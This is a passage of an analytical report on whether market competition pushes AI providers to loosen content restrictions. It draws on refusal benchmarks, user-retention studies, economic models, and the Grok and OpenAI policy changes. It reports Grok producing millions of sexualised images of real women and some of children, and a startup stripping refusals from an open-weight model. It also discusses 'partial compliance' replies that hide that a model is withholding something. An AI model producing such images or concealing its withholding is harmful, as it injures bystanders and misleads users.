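Anthropic has become more permissive about politics but less permissive about biology and computer security. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, many customers complained that the model refused harmless requests on the latter two subjects, according to *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026). Claude Opus 4.7 also did poorly in *RefusalBench* at telling harmless prompts from dangerous ones, which fits this pattern.

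### More than one scale

The table gives the percentage of requests that each company's model refused. The first column of figures comes from Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues and the other three from the Oversight Board. The two studies used different models, and the Board tested two from Google, which the table lists separately.

| Provider | Controversial opinions | Criticism of permissive governments | Criticism of restrictive governments | Violence against authorities |
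|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 27 | 16 | 59 | over 97 |
| DeepSeek | 20 | 7 | 35 | over 97 |
| Google | 9 | 1 (Pro), 0 (Flash) | 30 (Pro), 0 (Flash) | 96 (Pro), 72 (Flash) |
| Meta | 5 | 0 | 30 | 91 |
| OpenAI | 20 | 23 | 24 | over 97 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 73 |

(The Anthropic figures from the Board are for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The larger Claude Opus 4.1 was considerably stricter about permissive governments.)

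The models rank differently from column to column. Of the models shown, OpenAI's refused the most criticism of permissive governments, but only Grok and Gemini 3 Flash refused less criticism of restrictive ones. Gemini 3 Flash never refused a request for a critical flyer and justified violence against the authorities more often than any other model, yet it was among the least likely to give a political opinion.

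xAI looks like the most permissive provider in the table, and its written rules are the loosest too. It was the only one of the eight companies in Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues' study without a policy on hate speech, and its terms warn users that they may encounter "coarse language, crude humor, sexual situations, or violence". In biology, however, it is fairly strict. Grok 4.20's score of 0.787 in *RefusalBench* means that it refused at least 79 percent of the dangerous research prompts. Weidener and colleagues found the opposite with DeepSeek V3.2, which refused only 0.6 percent of all their research prompts. Yet the same DeepSeek model refused 35 percent of the Oversight Board's requests for criticism of restrictive governments.

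So a user with access to both companies can get the political flyers from xAI and the biology from DeepSeek, which is more than either company permits alone. No provider is the most permissive in everything, so the effective limit must be worked out separately for each category of behaviour.

A company's home country doesn't fully determine its limits either. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, both Chinese, were at opposite ends of the biology results. But home country does seem to matter on subjects that are sensitive in China. Dai and colleagues found that DeepSeek refused about 31 percent of Wikipedia pages on these subjects, compared with 0.4 percent for GPT-5.

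Even a breakdown by subject can be too coarse. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) sorted about 200 requests into 14 categories of harm and found that models differed in which category they refused least. Across all models, the refusal rate ranged from 47 percent for specialised advice to about 95 percent for violent crime. The rates for individual models are rough because each category had so few requests.

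Counting refusals also misses restrictions on what a model writes when it does answer. When the Oversight Board's researchers asked DeepSeek-V3.2 for yes-or-no opinions on Chinese leaders and institutions, all 60 usable answers were favourable to the authorities. A count of refusals records these as compliance. The Future of Free Speech also reported a finding by Princeton researchers that some models, when asked for a post opposing a view, wrote one supporting it 22 percent of the time. A user who receives such a post has been denied what they asked for, as with a refusal, and may have the same reason to try another company.

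### Whether the looser provider is good enough

Users who move to a looser major provider for everyday writing lose little quality. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives ratings from Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026, the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of one another. With a 25-point gap, the higher-rated model would win about 54 percent of the time. xAI, the most permissive of the four on political speech, was in second place. DeepSeek was 79 points behind Anthropic, so it would lose about 61 percent of comparisons with Anthropic's model.

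People who need a model for difficult technical work have fewer providers to choose from. The ten highest-ranked models in Epoch AI's *Models*, a database that scores general capability, all came from OpenAI or Anthropic and had closed weights. Someone who needs a model of that quality and is refused by both companies has no equally good alternative.

### Models with their refusals removed

All the comparisons above test models roughly as their makers released them. But anyone can download an open-weight model and alter it, including the safeguards its maker built in.

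Abliteration, a startup in Palo Alto, has made a business of this. At the end of August 2026 it launched a version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released earlier that month, with most of the refusals removed. It advertises AI that "doesn't say no" and promotes the model for work such as offensive computer security, which other models often refuse. The company says that the original model's reasoning and coding abilities are unchanged. It keeps two restrictions: a spokesperson told Wright that its models will not write text describing child sexual abuse material or self-harm. (They can't produce images or video.)

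Its likely customers include people with legitimate reasons to be annoyed, such as security professionals whose harmless requests Anthropic's model refused. The product is more useful both to them and to anyone with worse intentions, and neither group has to persuade a major provider to loosen its rules.

Abliteration makes the weakest-link claim easier to defend for tasks where GLM-5.3 is good enough. For those tasks there is almost no effective limit, except on the two subjects that Abliteration still refuses. Even those restrictions bind only Abliteration's own customers, because someone else can alter Z.ai's published weights without adopting the same restrictions. We would therefore learn little about what people can get from Z.ai's model by testing Z.ai's own chatbot. A company can train its model to refuse a great deal and still, by publishing the weights, enable others to offer the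 most permissive version on the market.

The same fact weakens the claim as an argument about major providers. If a modified open-weight model already provides a given type of help, determined users could get it even if Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all adopted the strictest rules in the table. Those companies' rules would still affect casual users, who rarely look for a product like Abliteration's. But they would limit determined users only on tasks that open-weight models can't yet do well.

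## Whether refusals cost a provider its users

The big companies' rules still matter to casual users, whom a company might also lose by refusing their requests. Premise 5 is that refusals drive users away, and premise 6 is that loosening the rules brings them back or keeps them from leaving. There is now good evidence about what people do in the minutes after a refusal, but very little about which provider they use a few months later.

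### Whether the conversation goes on

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used logs of real conversations to estimate how many people stop talking to a model because it refused them. Simply comparing refused conversations with answered ones overstates the effect, because people who make risky requests tend to leave early whatever the model replies. With Koala-13b, an early open-weight model, users who were refused were 21 percentage points less likely to continue than users who got an answer. When Kireyev compared comparable conversations, the difference shrank to about 3 points.

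Chatbots generate text partly at random, so the same model may refuse a request once and comply with it the next time. Kireyev used this randomness to compare refused requests with similar ones that were fulfilled. In the logs of GPT-4 Turbo, ten conversations opened with an identical request for an episode of a cartoon series. The model refused nine times and complied once. Because the openings were the same, chance determined which request was fulfilled, much as in a randomized experiment.

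Few requests repeat word for word, so Kireyev also matched near-duplicates and adjusted statistically for the remaining differences. Software turned each opening message into 1,024 numbers that represent its meaning, and OpenAI's moderation tool gave it a score for risk. From these, Kireyev estimated how likely the model was to refuse each message, and how likely the sender was to continue after a refusal or after an answer. The effect of a refusal is

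τ = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1]

where T is 1 if the model's first reply was a refusal, and Y is 1 if the user then sent another message. Y(1) is the outcome after a refusal and Y(0) the outcome after an answer. So τ compares what refused users did with what the same users would have done if the model had complied. An effect of −10 points means that of every 100 refused users, ten stopped who would otherwise have gone on.

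The conversations came from two public collections. LMSYS-Chat-1M dates from April to August 2023, when visitors to a research site could try various models. WildChat comes from a free chatbot site that ran OpenAI's models, and the part Kireyev used runs from 2023 to July 2025. For WildChat, Kireyev drew one sample from general traffic and another only from conversations with a risky opening. This gave 19 combinations of a model and a sample, 13 of which had enough data for a precise estimate.

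| Model | Sample | Change in users who continue (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | WildChat, risky | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | WildChat, risky | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33b | LMSYS | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | WildChat, risky | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, general | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
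| Vicuna-13b | LMSYS | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, risky | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, risky | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
| Koala-13b | LMSYS | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, general | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | WildChat, risky | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| Llama-13b (no safety training) | LMSYS | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | WildChat, risky | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

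In the first seven rows, refusals clearly made people stop, with losses of about 3 to 17 points. In the other six, the data are compatible with no effect. The interval for GPT-4.1-mini is narrow enough to rule out a loss of even one point, while the interval for GPT-4o-mini on risky requests includes both no loss and a loss of 11 points.

The seven losses look fairly solid. For four of them, a hidden factor would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal to explain the result away. Kireyev repeated the analysis with a second AI judge deciding what counted as a refusal, and all the losses except Vicuna-13b's stayed significant. With the first judge, the model without safety training showed no loss, which suggested that people object to refusals mainly from safety-trained models. The second analysis weakens that interpretation because it found a small but significant loss for that model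 too.

GPT-3.5 Turbo is the exception, because its users seemed to continue more often after a refusal. Kireyev attributes this to a group of people who kept pressing the same request. Restricting the comparison to different users lowered the estimate from 8.2 points to 1.9. Persistence was also common elsewhere. Across all 13 combinations, 58 percent of messages after a refusal repeated or rephrased the request, and another 20 percent tried to pressure or trick the model into complying. A user who continues is therefore often still trying to get what the model refused, and may be no happier than one who left.

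### What the study can't show

Kireyev measured whether a conversation continued, not whether the user changed provider. Someone who stopped typing may have opened a rival's chatbot, given up on the idea, or come back the next morning with a different question. On a paid service, a user who carried on could still cancel a week later, but WildChat had no subscriptions. Its visitors, like those of the LMSYS site, were disproportionately enthusiasts and testers, and Kireyev warns against applying the numbers to consumer products.

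Many of the models are also old. The newest is GPT-4.1-mini, from April 2025, and the only Anthropic models are two early versions of Claude with too few refusals for a precise estimate. Among the risky WildChat conversations, the losses mostly shrink with each newer OpenAI model, from 17 points for the first GPT-4 to almost nothing for GPT-4.1-mini. But the users changed along with the models, so this trend doesn't establish that refusals became less annoying. Differences between users matter a great deal, since the same version of GPT-4o lost 7.6 points per refusal in general traffic and 2.9 in the risky sample.

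The strictest models are the hardest to study in this way, so we know least about the models whose refusals might drive away the most users. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68 percent of risky requests, and its refusals were so predictable that there was little chance variation to learn from. Kireyev had to leave it out of the main results.

### From refusals to lost users

Suppose that 2 percent of conversations meet a refusal, and that each refusal costs 10 points of continuation. Then

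0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002

so the provider loses 0.2 percent of all its conversations, or two in a thousand. Kireyev's own figures for GPT-4o in general traffic come out close to this. The model refused 540 risky openings in a sample of 14,848 conversations. At 7.6 points each, those refusals ended about 41 conversations early, which is 0.28 percent.

A provider that halved its refusals would gain one conversation in a thousand, which seems too little to force any provider to loosen its restrictions. Making its model slightly faster or smarter would probably gain it more.

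The average doesn't show how unevenly refusals fall across users, however. Someone who uses a chatbot for dark fiction and meets a refusal in a third of conversations would lose more than 3 percent of their conversations. Refusals would therefore affect a company that sells mainly to such people differently from one whose customers want help with spreadsheets.

A refusal that ends a conversation early can also make the user leave the provider for good. A person who starts ten conversations a week starts 520 a year, and at the rates above, about one of them ends early because of a refusal. If one in 20 of those refusals made the person leave, the provider would lose 5 percent of these users a year, and its managers would certainly notice. If it were one in a thousand, they wouldn't. We can't learn from conversation logs which rate is closer to the truth. Kireyev cites a 2020 study of a banking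 chatbot in which a single failure to make progress came before about 45 percent of long-term departures. This shows that some people leave after one bad exchange, but to estimate the rate we would need to know how many had one and stayed.

### Which answer people prefer

People who see a refusal and an answer side by side hardly ever choose the refusal. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 votes from Arena, then called Chatbot Arena. Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand and used them to train a classifier that sorted the rest. The classifier separated ethical refusals, such as declining to help with hacking, from technical ones, such as having no access to today's gold price.

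| Type of reply | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Answer with an ethical caveat | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% |

An ethical refusal beat an ordinary answer only 4 percent of the time. People apparently resent a model that refuses on ethical grounds more than one that is unable to help. Replies that voiced an ethical concern but still completed the task did as well as ordinary ones. The penalty for refusing was smaller when the request was plainly about something like crime, and when the refusal was detailed and addressed the user's request.

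These votes exaggerate the commercial cost of refusals. An Arena user sees a rival's answer on the same screen, while a ChatGPT user would have to go and find one. Pasch also didn't adjust for the kinds of request that draw refusals, as Kireyev later did. Ethical refusals were only 2.7 percent of replies, so even if they are very unpopular, they have a limited effect on a model's overall rating.

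Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used the same kind of votes to estimate how refusals affect market shares. The closed models in their data gave better answers but refused more, so weaker open-source models could win on risky prompts where they would have lost on quality. They found that if every model had to follow the same moderation policy, the market could become more concentrated in favour of the closed models. This is the pattern premise 5 requires, in which users choose a worse model because the better one refuses. But the market shares are estimated from votes, and nobody in the data switched products.

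A company that dislikes losing these comparisons can also change how it refuses, without changing what it refuses. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people to try out four simulated chatbots each. For every request, participants read a motive to adopt, either innocent or malicious, and then rated one of five replies:

- a flat refusal
- a refusal with reasons
- a refusal that offers something related
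- "partial compliance", meaning general information with no usable detail and no mention of refusing
- full compliance

Participants liked full compliance best, and their ratings barely changed when they were playing someone with bad intentions. Among the replies that withheld something, partial compliance did best by a wide margin, cutting negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. Zheng and colleagues also found that nine leading models rarely respond with partial compliance.

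The ratings included how willing people were to use the chatbot again, but it is easy to say yes in a survey, and participants had no real need for the answers. Real conversations provide some support, as Kireyev found in logs of the November 2023 GPT-4 Turbo that short refusals led to a drop of 16.6 points and long ones to a drop of 9.6. Better wording might recover a good part of the loss, which weakens the case that a provider must loosen its restrictions to keep its users. The ratings also don't capture a drawback of partial compliance, which works by not telling users that the model is holding something back. Users who find out may trust the model less than if it had refused.

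### Where blocked users go

The clearest measurements of substitution come from pornography sites. Since 2023, 25 US states have required such sites to check that visitors are adults. Pornhub, the largest, responded by blocking access from nearly all of those states. Its two main rivals, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the laws and stayed open, so users who lost access to Pornhub still had close substitutes.

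Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, registered their hypotheses in advance and then compared Google searches in the affected states with a weighted mix of states that had no such law. Reason quotes their results after three months: searches for the largest complying site fell by 51 percent, while searches for the largest non-complying one rose by 48.1 percent. Searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location and so get round a state's block, rose by 23.6 percent. (Another version of *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* puts the fall at 46.6 percent and the rise in VPN searches at 34.2 percent.)

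The percentages have different bases, and people search for a site for many reasons, including news about it, so the figures don't show that nearly everyone who left Pornhub went to a rival. Google also assigns a search to a state by the user's apparent location, so a person using a VPN drops out of the count for their own state.

Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, avoided these problems by using records of the sites that people actually visited. Their panel had about 550,000 US internet users, whose home locations were known whether or not they used a VPN. Of every 100 hours that people had spent on the top 25 adult sites before the restrictions:

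- about 50 were on sites that never restricted access, and continued there
- 30 continued on the blocked sites by way of a VPN
- 10 moved from blocked sites to ones that were still open
- 10 disappeared

Ninety of the 100 hours remained, which is the important figure for the weakest-link claim. The strictest sites' restrictions did little to limit what determined adults could get.

The 50 hours that the restrictions affected are the better test of the competitive-pressure claim. The blocked sites lost 20 of those hours, a heavy loss of 40 percent, but only 10 went to competitors. Another 30 stayed with the blocked sites through VPNs, even though the rivals were free and needed no special software. People also did not move to obscure sites outside the top 25. If users are this attached to a pornography site, which has little information about them, they may well be even slower to leave a chatbot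 that remembers their projects.

The comparison with AI is loose because a model that refuses one request will still answer the next, whereas Pornhub shut people out completely. The panel mostly tracked desktop computers and missed private browsing. It also included only adults, though Brown and colleagues argue that the behaviour of 18-to-24-year-olds gives a reasonable hint about teenagers.

The contrast between a 40 percent loss and the 0.2 percent in the earlier illustration still suggests that a provider loses far more by withdrawing the main thing people came for than by declining an occasional request.

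Companion apps are closer to Pornhub's position than ChatGPT is. In February 2023 the app Replika removed erotic role-play, a feature that many of its subscribers were paying for. They protested loudly, and to placate them the company restored it the following month, but only for people who had joined before February. The episode supports premises 5 and 6 for a company of this kind, although it doesn't show how many people left or which apps they went to.

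Character.AI, another companion service, moved the other way in November 2025, when it stopped under-18s from holding open-ended chats with its characters. It was facing lawsuits over harm to teenagers, and presumably knew that some of them would switch to other services. This is consistent with premise 7 being false, because a company can expect to lose users by tightening its restrictions and still judge that the legal and reputational harm from staying permissive would be greater.

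### When customers pay for safety

How companies respond to the loss of users depends on what else they stand to lose. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, built a mathematical model in which competition makes firms more careful. One provider sells an AI model to several firms that compete with one another, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot for their customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency suffers the embarrassment or the fine. Events then unfold in four steps:

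1. The provider decides how much to invest in making its model safe.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for using it.
3. Each firm decides how much further safety training to add.
4. The firms compete for customers by choosing how much to sell.

A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

cᵢ = a + b / (kᵢ + n^ρ)^β

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and the second term is the cost of accidents. It falls as the firm's own investment kᵢ or the provider's investment n rises. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, reflects that the provider's general training suits a firm's particular needs less well than the firm's own. The number b measures how expensive accidents are, and β how quickly training prevents them. Each firm then does best by investing

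k\* = max(0, k_m − n^ρ), where k_m = (βbA / λ)^(1/(1+β))

The price of investment is λ, and A measures how strongly a firm's profit responds to its own costs. The firm has a target level of safety, k_m, and adds to what the provider has done until it reaches that level.

Competition enters through A. A firm that has fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take sales from its rivals. The firms as a group gain nothing from sales that merely move between them, and if they acted together they would ignore this benefit and invest less. Let m be the number of firms and γ, between 0 and 1, the similarity of their products. Then A exceeds the value that would be best for joint profits by a factor of

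(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ)

With five firms, γ = 0.5 and β = 1, this factor is 2.33, and each firm's target is about 1.5 times the level that would maximise the industry's profits.

However, "more" here means more than a cartel would choose, and adding competitors doesn't necessarily make products safer. If the number of firms rises from two to five and the other numbers stay the same, each firm's target falls by about 17 percent, because each sells less and has less to gain from preventing accidents.

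A provider's investment in safety helps every firm, but bargaining gives the provider only part of the benefit, so it may invest less than the industry as a whole would like. The firms would pay it to invest more if they could act together, but each negotiates alone and would rather let the others pay. In Tsoy's model, a required minimum level of safety raises investment but lowers profits, and too strict a minimum can drive the provider out of the market.

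This is a plausible account of the travel agency, or of any business that fears its chatbot will end up in the news. It applies much less to competition on permissiveness, for two reasons. First, the rivals in the model are the provider's customers rather than other providers. Second, Tsoy argues that adding more providers would change the fees but not the investments, so long as switching between them is difficult, but the worry that a permissive provider will attract a strict one's users assumes that switching is easy.

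The model also assumes that extra safety training never makes the AI less useful. Tsoy counts refusing to assist with misconduct among the things such training improves, but no customer in the model resents a refusal, so the model omits the trade-off central to premise 5. Firms in the model invest in safety only to avoid costs to themselves, so they have no reason to prevent harm to bystanders that nobody traces back to them. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks.

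### When new companies can afford to be looser

In *Safety vs. Performance*, Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2025) focus on the trade-off between safety and usefulness. They assume that an unsafe model seriously damages an established company's reputation but harms a newcomer's less, and ask how much training data the newcomer needs to compete.

The mathematics is simplest for an established company with unlimited data. Let D be the disagreement between the most useful model and the safest one, so that D is zero if the two goals never conflict. Let α be the weight that training puts on usefulness, with 1 − α on safety. The resulting model falls short of perfect usefulness by (1 − α)²D and of perfect safety by α²D. If the public will tolerate a safety shortfall of at most τ, and τ is smaller than D, the company chooses α = √(τ/D). This leaves a usefulness shortfall of

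(√D − √τ)²

If D is 1, an established company allowed a safety shortfall of 0.25 must put half the weight on safety, which gives it a usefulness shortfall of 0.25. A newcomer allowed a safety shortfall of 0.64 can put a weight of 0.8 on usefulness, and with unlimited data its usefulness shortfall would be only 0.04. Limited data will add errors to the newcomer's model, but they can raise its usefulness shortfall by 0.21 before it becomes less useful than the established company's. A newcomer can therefore enter the market with far less data than the established company has.

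If this is right, small companies will tend to supply the more permissive products, and large companies will face that competition without being free to match it. The pornography market fits the assumption quite well. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pornhub complied partly because it was the best-known site and had already had a scandal over child abuse material, while its rivals could rely on being less visible.

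The assumption may fail for AI companies that are new but famous, because a company whose owner is constantly in the news gets little benefit from being small. The leniency should also end as a newcomer grows, so a company that won its users by being permissive might have to become stricter once it had them. The model covers only the decision to enter the market, so it doesn't address this. It is also a model of linear regression, which is much simpler than training a chatbot, and it treats safety and usefulness as two targets that everyone agrees on. It is unclear what the public's tolerance τ would measure where people disagree about whether a restriction makes anything safer, as with erotica or political satire.

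### Falling behind

A company that is losing may take risks that the leader would not. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested this with 338 people, who played in pairs as rival technology companies. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5. Unsafe development also earned more points immediately. It earned 2.4 against a safe opponent and 2 against an unsafe one, while safe development earned 1 and 0.6 respectively. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each extra round had a one-in-five chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points.

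At the finish, a winner who had chosen the unsafe option in every round faced a 10, 60 or 90 percent risk, depending on the group, of a setback that wiped out all their earnings. Choosing it in only half the rounds halved the risk.

The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. People chose the unsafe option about as often when the full risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent, and their general appetite for risk, measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices. The finding in the title comes from a later, exploratory analysis.

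In that analysis, the best predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one, which raised the odds by a factor of about 1.8. Position in the race was a less reliable predictor. When both players had just played safe, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by roughly a third, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen the unsafe option against a safe opponent, each step behind slightly lowered the estimated odds. So the evidence that people copy a rival's risks is considerably stronger than the evidence that falling behind makes them reckless. Even the copying is only an association, since each player's choices depend on everything that has happened so far.

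The experiment is about the race to build technology faster, so it bears only indirectly on permissiveness. Players had no customers to win or lose, and their choices couldn't hurt anyone outside the game. An unsafe choice left the opponent with fewer points and perhaps without the prize, but only the player who made it risked a setback. A company that loosens its rules on fraud or harassment mostly puts bystanders at risk rather than itself, so it should be more tempted to loosen them than these players were to choose the unsafe option. Every participant also had a rival, and the unsafe option earned more points in each round whatever the rival did. Some participants would presumably have chosen it without a rival, but no group played alone, so we can't tell how many.

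## Loosening to gain users: what Grok and ChatGPT show

Real companies have customers to lose, so their conduct is better evidence for the competitive-pressure claim than a game played for points. But a provider can loosen a rule for many reasons, so a loosening should count as evidence only if it meets two conditions. First, something should link it to winning or keeping users, such as an internal memo or the measure managers used to choose between two versions of a model. Second, stricter rivals should follow by loosening their own rules.

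People often leave out the second test, whether strict providers loosen their rules in reaction to looser ones, even though that is the claim. If a company drops a rule to stand out and its rivals keep theirs, the market has become more varied, but the pressure was too weak to move the rivals. For a rival's loosening to count as a reaction, it should be on the same subject and come after the first company's change. Two companies that relax their rules in the same month may both be reacting to something else, such as an election.

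xAI's chatbot Grok is the clearest case of a company loosening restrictions to win users. OpenAI had the most users to lose, so ChatGPT is a good place to look for a competitor's response.

### Grok and sexual content

For a long time Grok ranked dozens of places below ChatGPT in the app stores, which annoyed Elon Musk. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, described how xAI responded. It was based on internal documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of xAI and X, the social network that xAI owns.

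In spring 2025 xAI asked the staff who help train Grok to sign a waiver accepting exposure to sexual and violent material. After leaving his government post in May, Musk began spending much of his time at the company. He repeatedly promoted a new metric in meetings, "user active seconds", which measures how long people spend talking to the chatbot. Within weeks xAI released Ani, a flirtatious animated companion instructed to be jealous and possessive. Another companion was instructed to create a connection with users that "leaves them breathless and wanting more right now".

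xAI also changed how it trained the model. It had originally told staff to skip sexual material, so that Grok wouldn't learn to produce it, but by the summer it was letting them label such material. One person who worked on image generation estimated that Grok complied with about 90 percent of requests to "undress" somebody. Safety staff at X repeatedly warned managers that the tools might produce illegal images. xAI's own safety team had two or three members for most of the year.

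The companions easily pass the first test, since xAI built them to hold people's attention while Musk was measuring that attention in seconds. The evidence about images is weaker. Siddiqui and colleagues present the looser image rules as part of the same push for popularity, but they quote no memo giving that reason. Musk might have wanted a cruder Grok anyway, as he has long put sexual jokes into his businesses, such as marketing Tesla's cars as "S3XY".

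Grok trailed ChatGPT, which was stricter about sex, when xAI loosened it. xAI was therefore looking for something to offer that the market leader wouldn't, rather than trying to stop losing users to a looser rival.

### The images of December and January

In December 2025 xAI built its image-editing tools into X, so anyone with an account could ask Grok to alter a photograph and it would post the result publicly. On 31 December Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Users then flooded Grok with requests to undress real women, and some asked it to do the same to children.

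In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) of the New York Times counted more than 4.4 million images posted by Grok in nine days, about 14 times the 311,762 posted in the nine days before. The newspaper ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images, one to find pictures of women and the other to judge whether they were sexual, and reporters checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41 percent of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

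The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online abuse, estimated that there were about 3 million sexualised images. It took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of them, or 65 percent, were sexualised, and CCDH applied that share to the total of 4.6 million images. The two estimates are compatible because CCDH also counted images of men and children. It classed any picture of a person in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, so its total may include some harmless images.

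CCDH extrapolated its figure of more than 23,000 sexualised images of children from 101 that it found in the sample. Sampling error alone means the true number could be between about 19,000 and 28,000.

Software for undressing people in photographs existed long before this. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Loosening by one more company still made a great difference, because many people who had never looked for such a tool now had one inside an app they already used, and the victims were bystanders. The lowest level of restriction available anywhere hardly changed, but the restrictions that an ordinary user met fell sharply, so the most permissive provider did not set the limit for everyone.

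X responded on 8 January by limiting image creation on the network to paying users, which cut the volume significantly. On 14 January, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, it said that nobody could prompt Grok's account on the network for pictures of real people in revealing clothing, but the separate Grok app reportedly still undressed people. xAI promised to block such requests in the app too, but only where the images are illegal. Siddiqui and colleagues found that users in the United States could still make them in the app. By then several governments had opened investigations.

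### What happened to Grok's user numbers

Daily downloads of the Grok app rose by 72 percent during the scandal, according to Sensor Tower figures cited by Siddiqui and colleagues, and Musk boasted that it was reaching first place in one country after another. Monthly downloads then fell by nearly 60 percent between January and April, according to figures in the Wall Street Journal reported by Social Media Today. Aaj TV's *Elon Musk’s Grok loses users in 2026 as rivals surge ahead* (2026) and Apptopia's *SpaceX IPO deep dive on Grok and X* give less dramatic figures, which measure use rather than downloads.

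| Research firm | What it measured | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor Tower | Daily downloads worldwide, 1–19 January against the same days in December | up 72% |
| AppMagic | Monthly downloads, January to April 2026 | from over 20 million to about 8.3 million |
| Similarweb | Daily mobile users worldwide, March to April 2026 | from 13.9 million to 12.2 million |
| Similarweb | Daily mobile users worldwide, April 2025 to April 2026 | up 83.5% |
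| Apptopia | Daily users worldwide, last quarter of 2025 to first quarter of 2026 | up 56% |

The rise in January has several possible causes besides looser rules. The controversy put Grok in the news every day, and some people surely downloaded it out of curiosity. Musk was promoting a new version of the model at the same time. Daily use had already grown 29 percent in the quarter before the scandal, according to Apptopia. Grok had also been permissive with sexual requests since the previous summer, so the changes in December were mostly in who could use the tools and how many people had heard of them.

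Downloads are a poor measure of the scandal because people could make the images that caused it without the app, using just an X account. Investor Tomasz Tunguz cites company filings showing that 117 million people a month used Grok's features across X, and app downloads miss many of them. The restrictions on X may also have increased downloads for a while by leading people to switch from one of the company's products to another, the app, where the rules were looser.

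The fall is just as hard to attribute. Social Media Today links it to reserving some functions for paying users, which is plausible for downloads. But X introduced its limits in January, and Grok was still losing daily users between March and April, according to Similarweb, when most of the limits' effect should already have appeared. A spike caused by news coverage would have faded without any restrictions. Aaj TV also mentions subscription limits, product changes and internal problems at xAI.

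Rivals were growing too. According to Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), Claude's share of the US market for chatbot apps rose from 1.5 percent in January to 13.1 percent in April. ChatGPT's share fell from 45.3 to 38.1 percent over the same months, although it had no image scandal to explain the drop. Claude was among the strictest models on political speech, and Anthropic had just refused the US Defense Department's terms. New users may have come because of Claude's coding skills or the news coverage rather than its refusals, but the refusals evidently didn't deter them.

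The figures don't establish that loosening won Grok many lasting users. Apptopia estimated that 36 percent of Grok's US users left in the first quarter of 2026, down from 45 percent in spring 2025 but still a high rate.

Better evidence that permissiveness keeps some customers came later in 2026. Herald Business, citing The Information, reported that more than half of Grok's traffic involved pornographic images and videos or adult role-play, according to two former xAI employees. Even Grok's coding model got many such requests, apparently because it was cheaper. Some engineers had left in disgust.

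Even if more than half of the traffic is pornographic, it could come from a minority of users. If one user in ten sends ten times as many requests as each of the others, that tenth accounts for about 53 percent of the total. The estimate also rests on only two former employees, though people who dealt with the requests every day would probably notice if most were pornographic. If the two are right, Grok depends heavily on people whom its larger rivals turn away, and tightening its rules would now be expensive.

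Keeping restrictions loose also carries financial risk. PC Gamer reported that xAI's parent company, SpaceX, had to tell investors in its share offering documents that Grok's "Spicy" image mode was a business risk. Satter, Wang and Dastin wrote for Reuters that it was unclear whether regulators might bar only xAI or all of SpaceX from some markets.

### OpenAI rewrites its rules

OpenAI began loosening before any of this. In February 2025 it published a longer version of its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) explained the change as a commitment to "intellectual freedom", meaning that people should be able to explore and debate ideas with AI "without arbitrary restrictions". The new version said that no idea is inherently off limits as long as the model does no significant harm, but it still ruled out detailed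 instructions for building a bomb.

Kowatek's *ChatGPT can now write erotica as OpenAI eases up on AI paternalism* quotes a passage from the same document in which OpenAI said that many users and developers had asked for a "grown-up mode" after the first version in May 2024. OpenAI said it was looking for ways to allow erotica and gore in suitable contexts, while drawing a hard line at uses such as sexual deepfakes.

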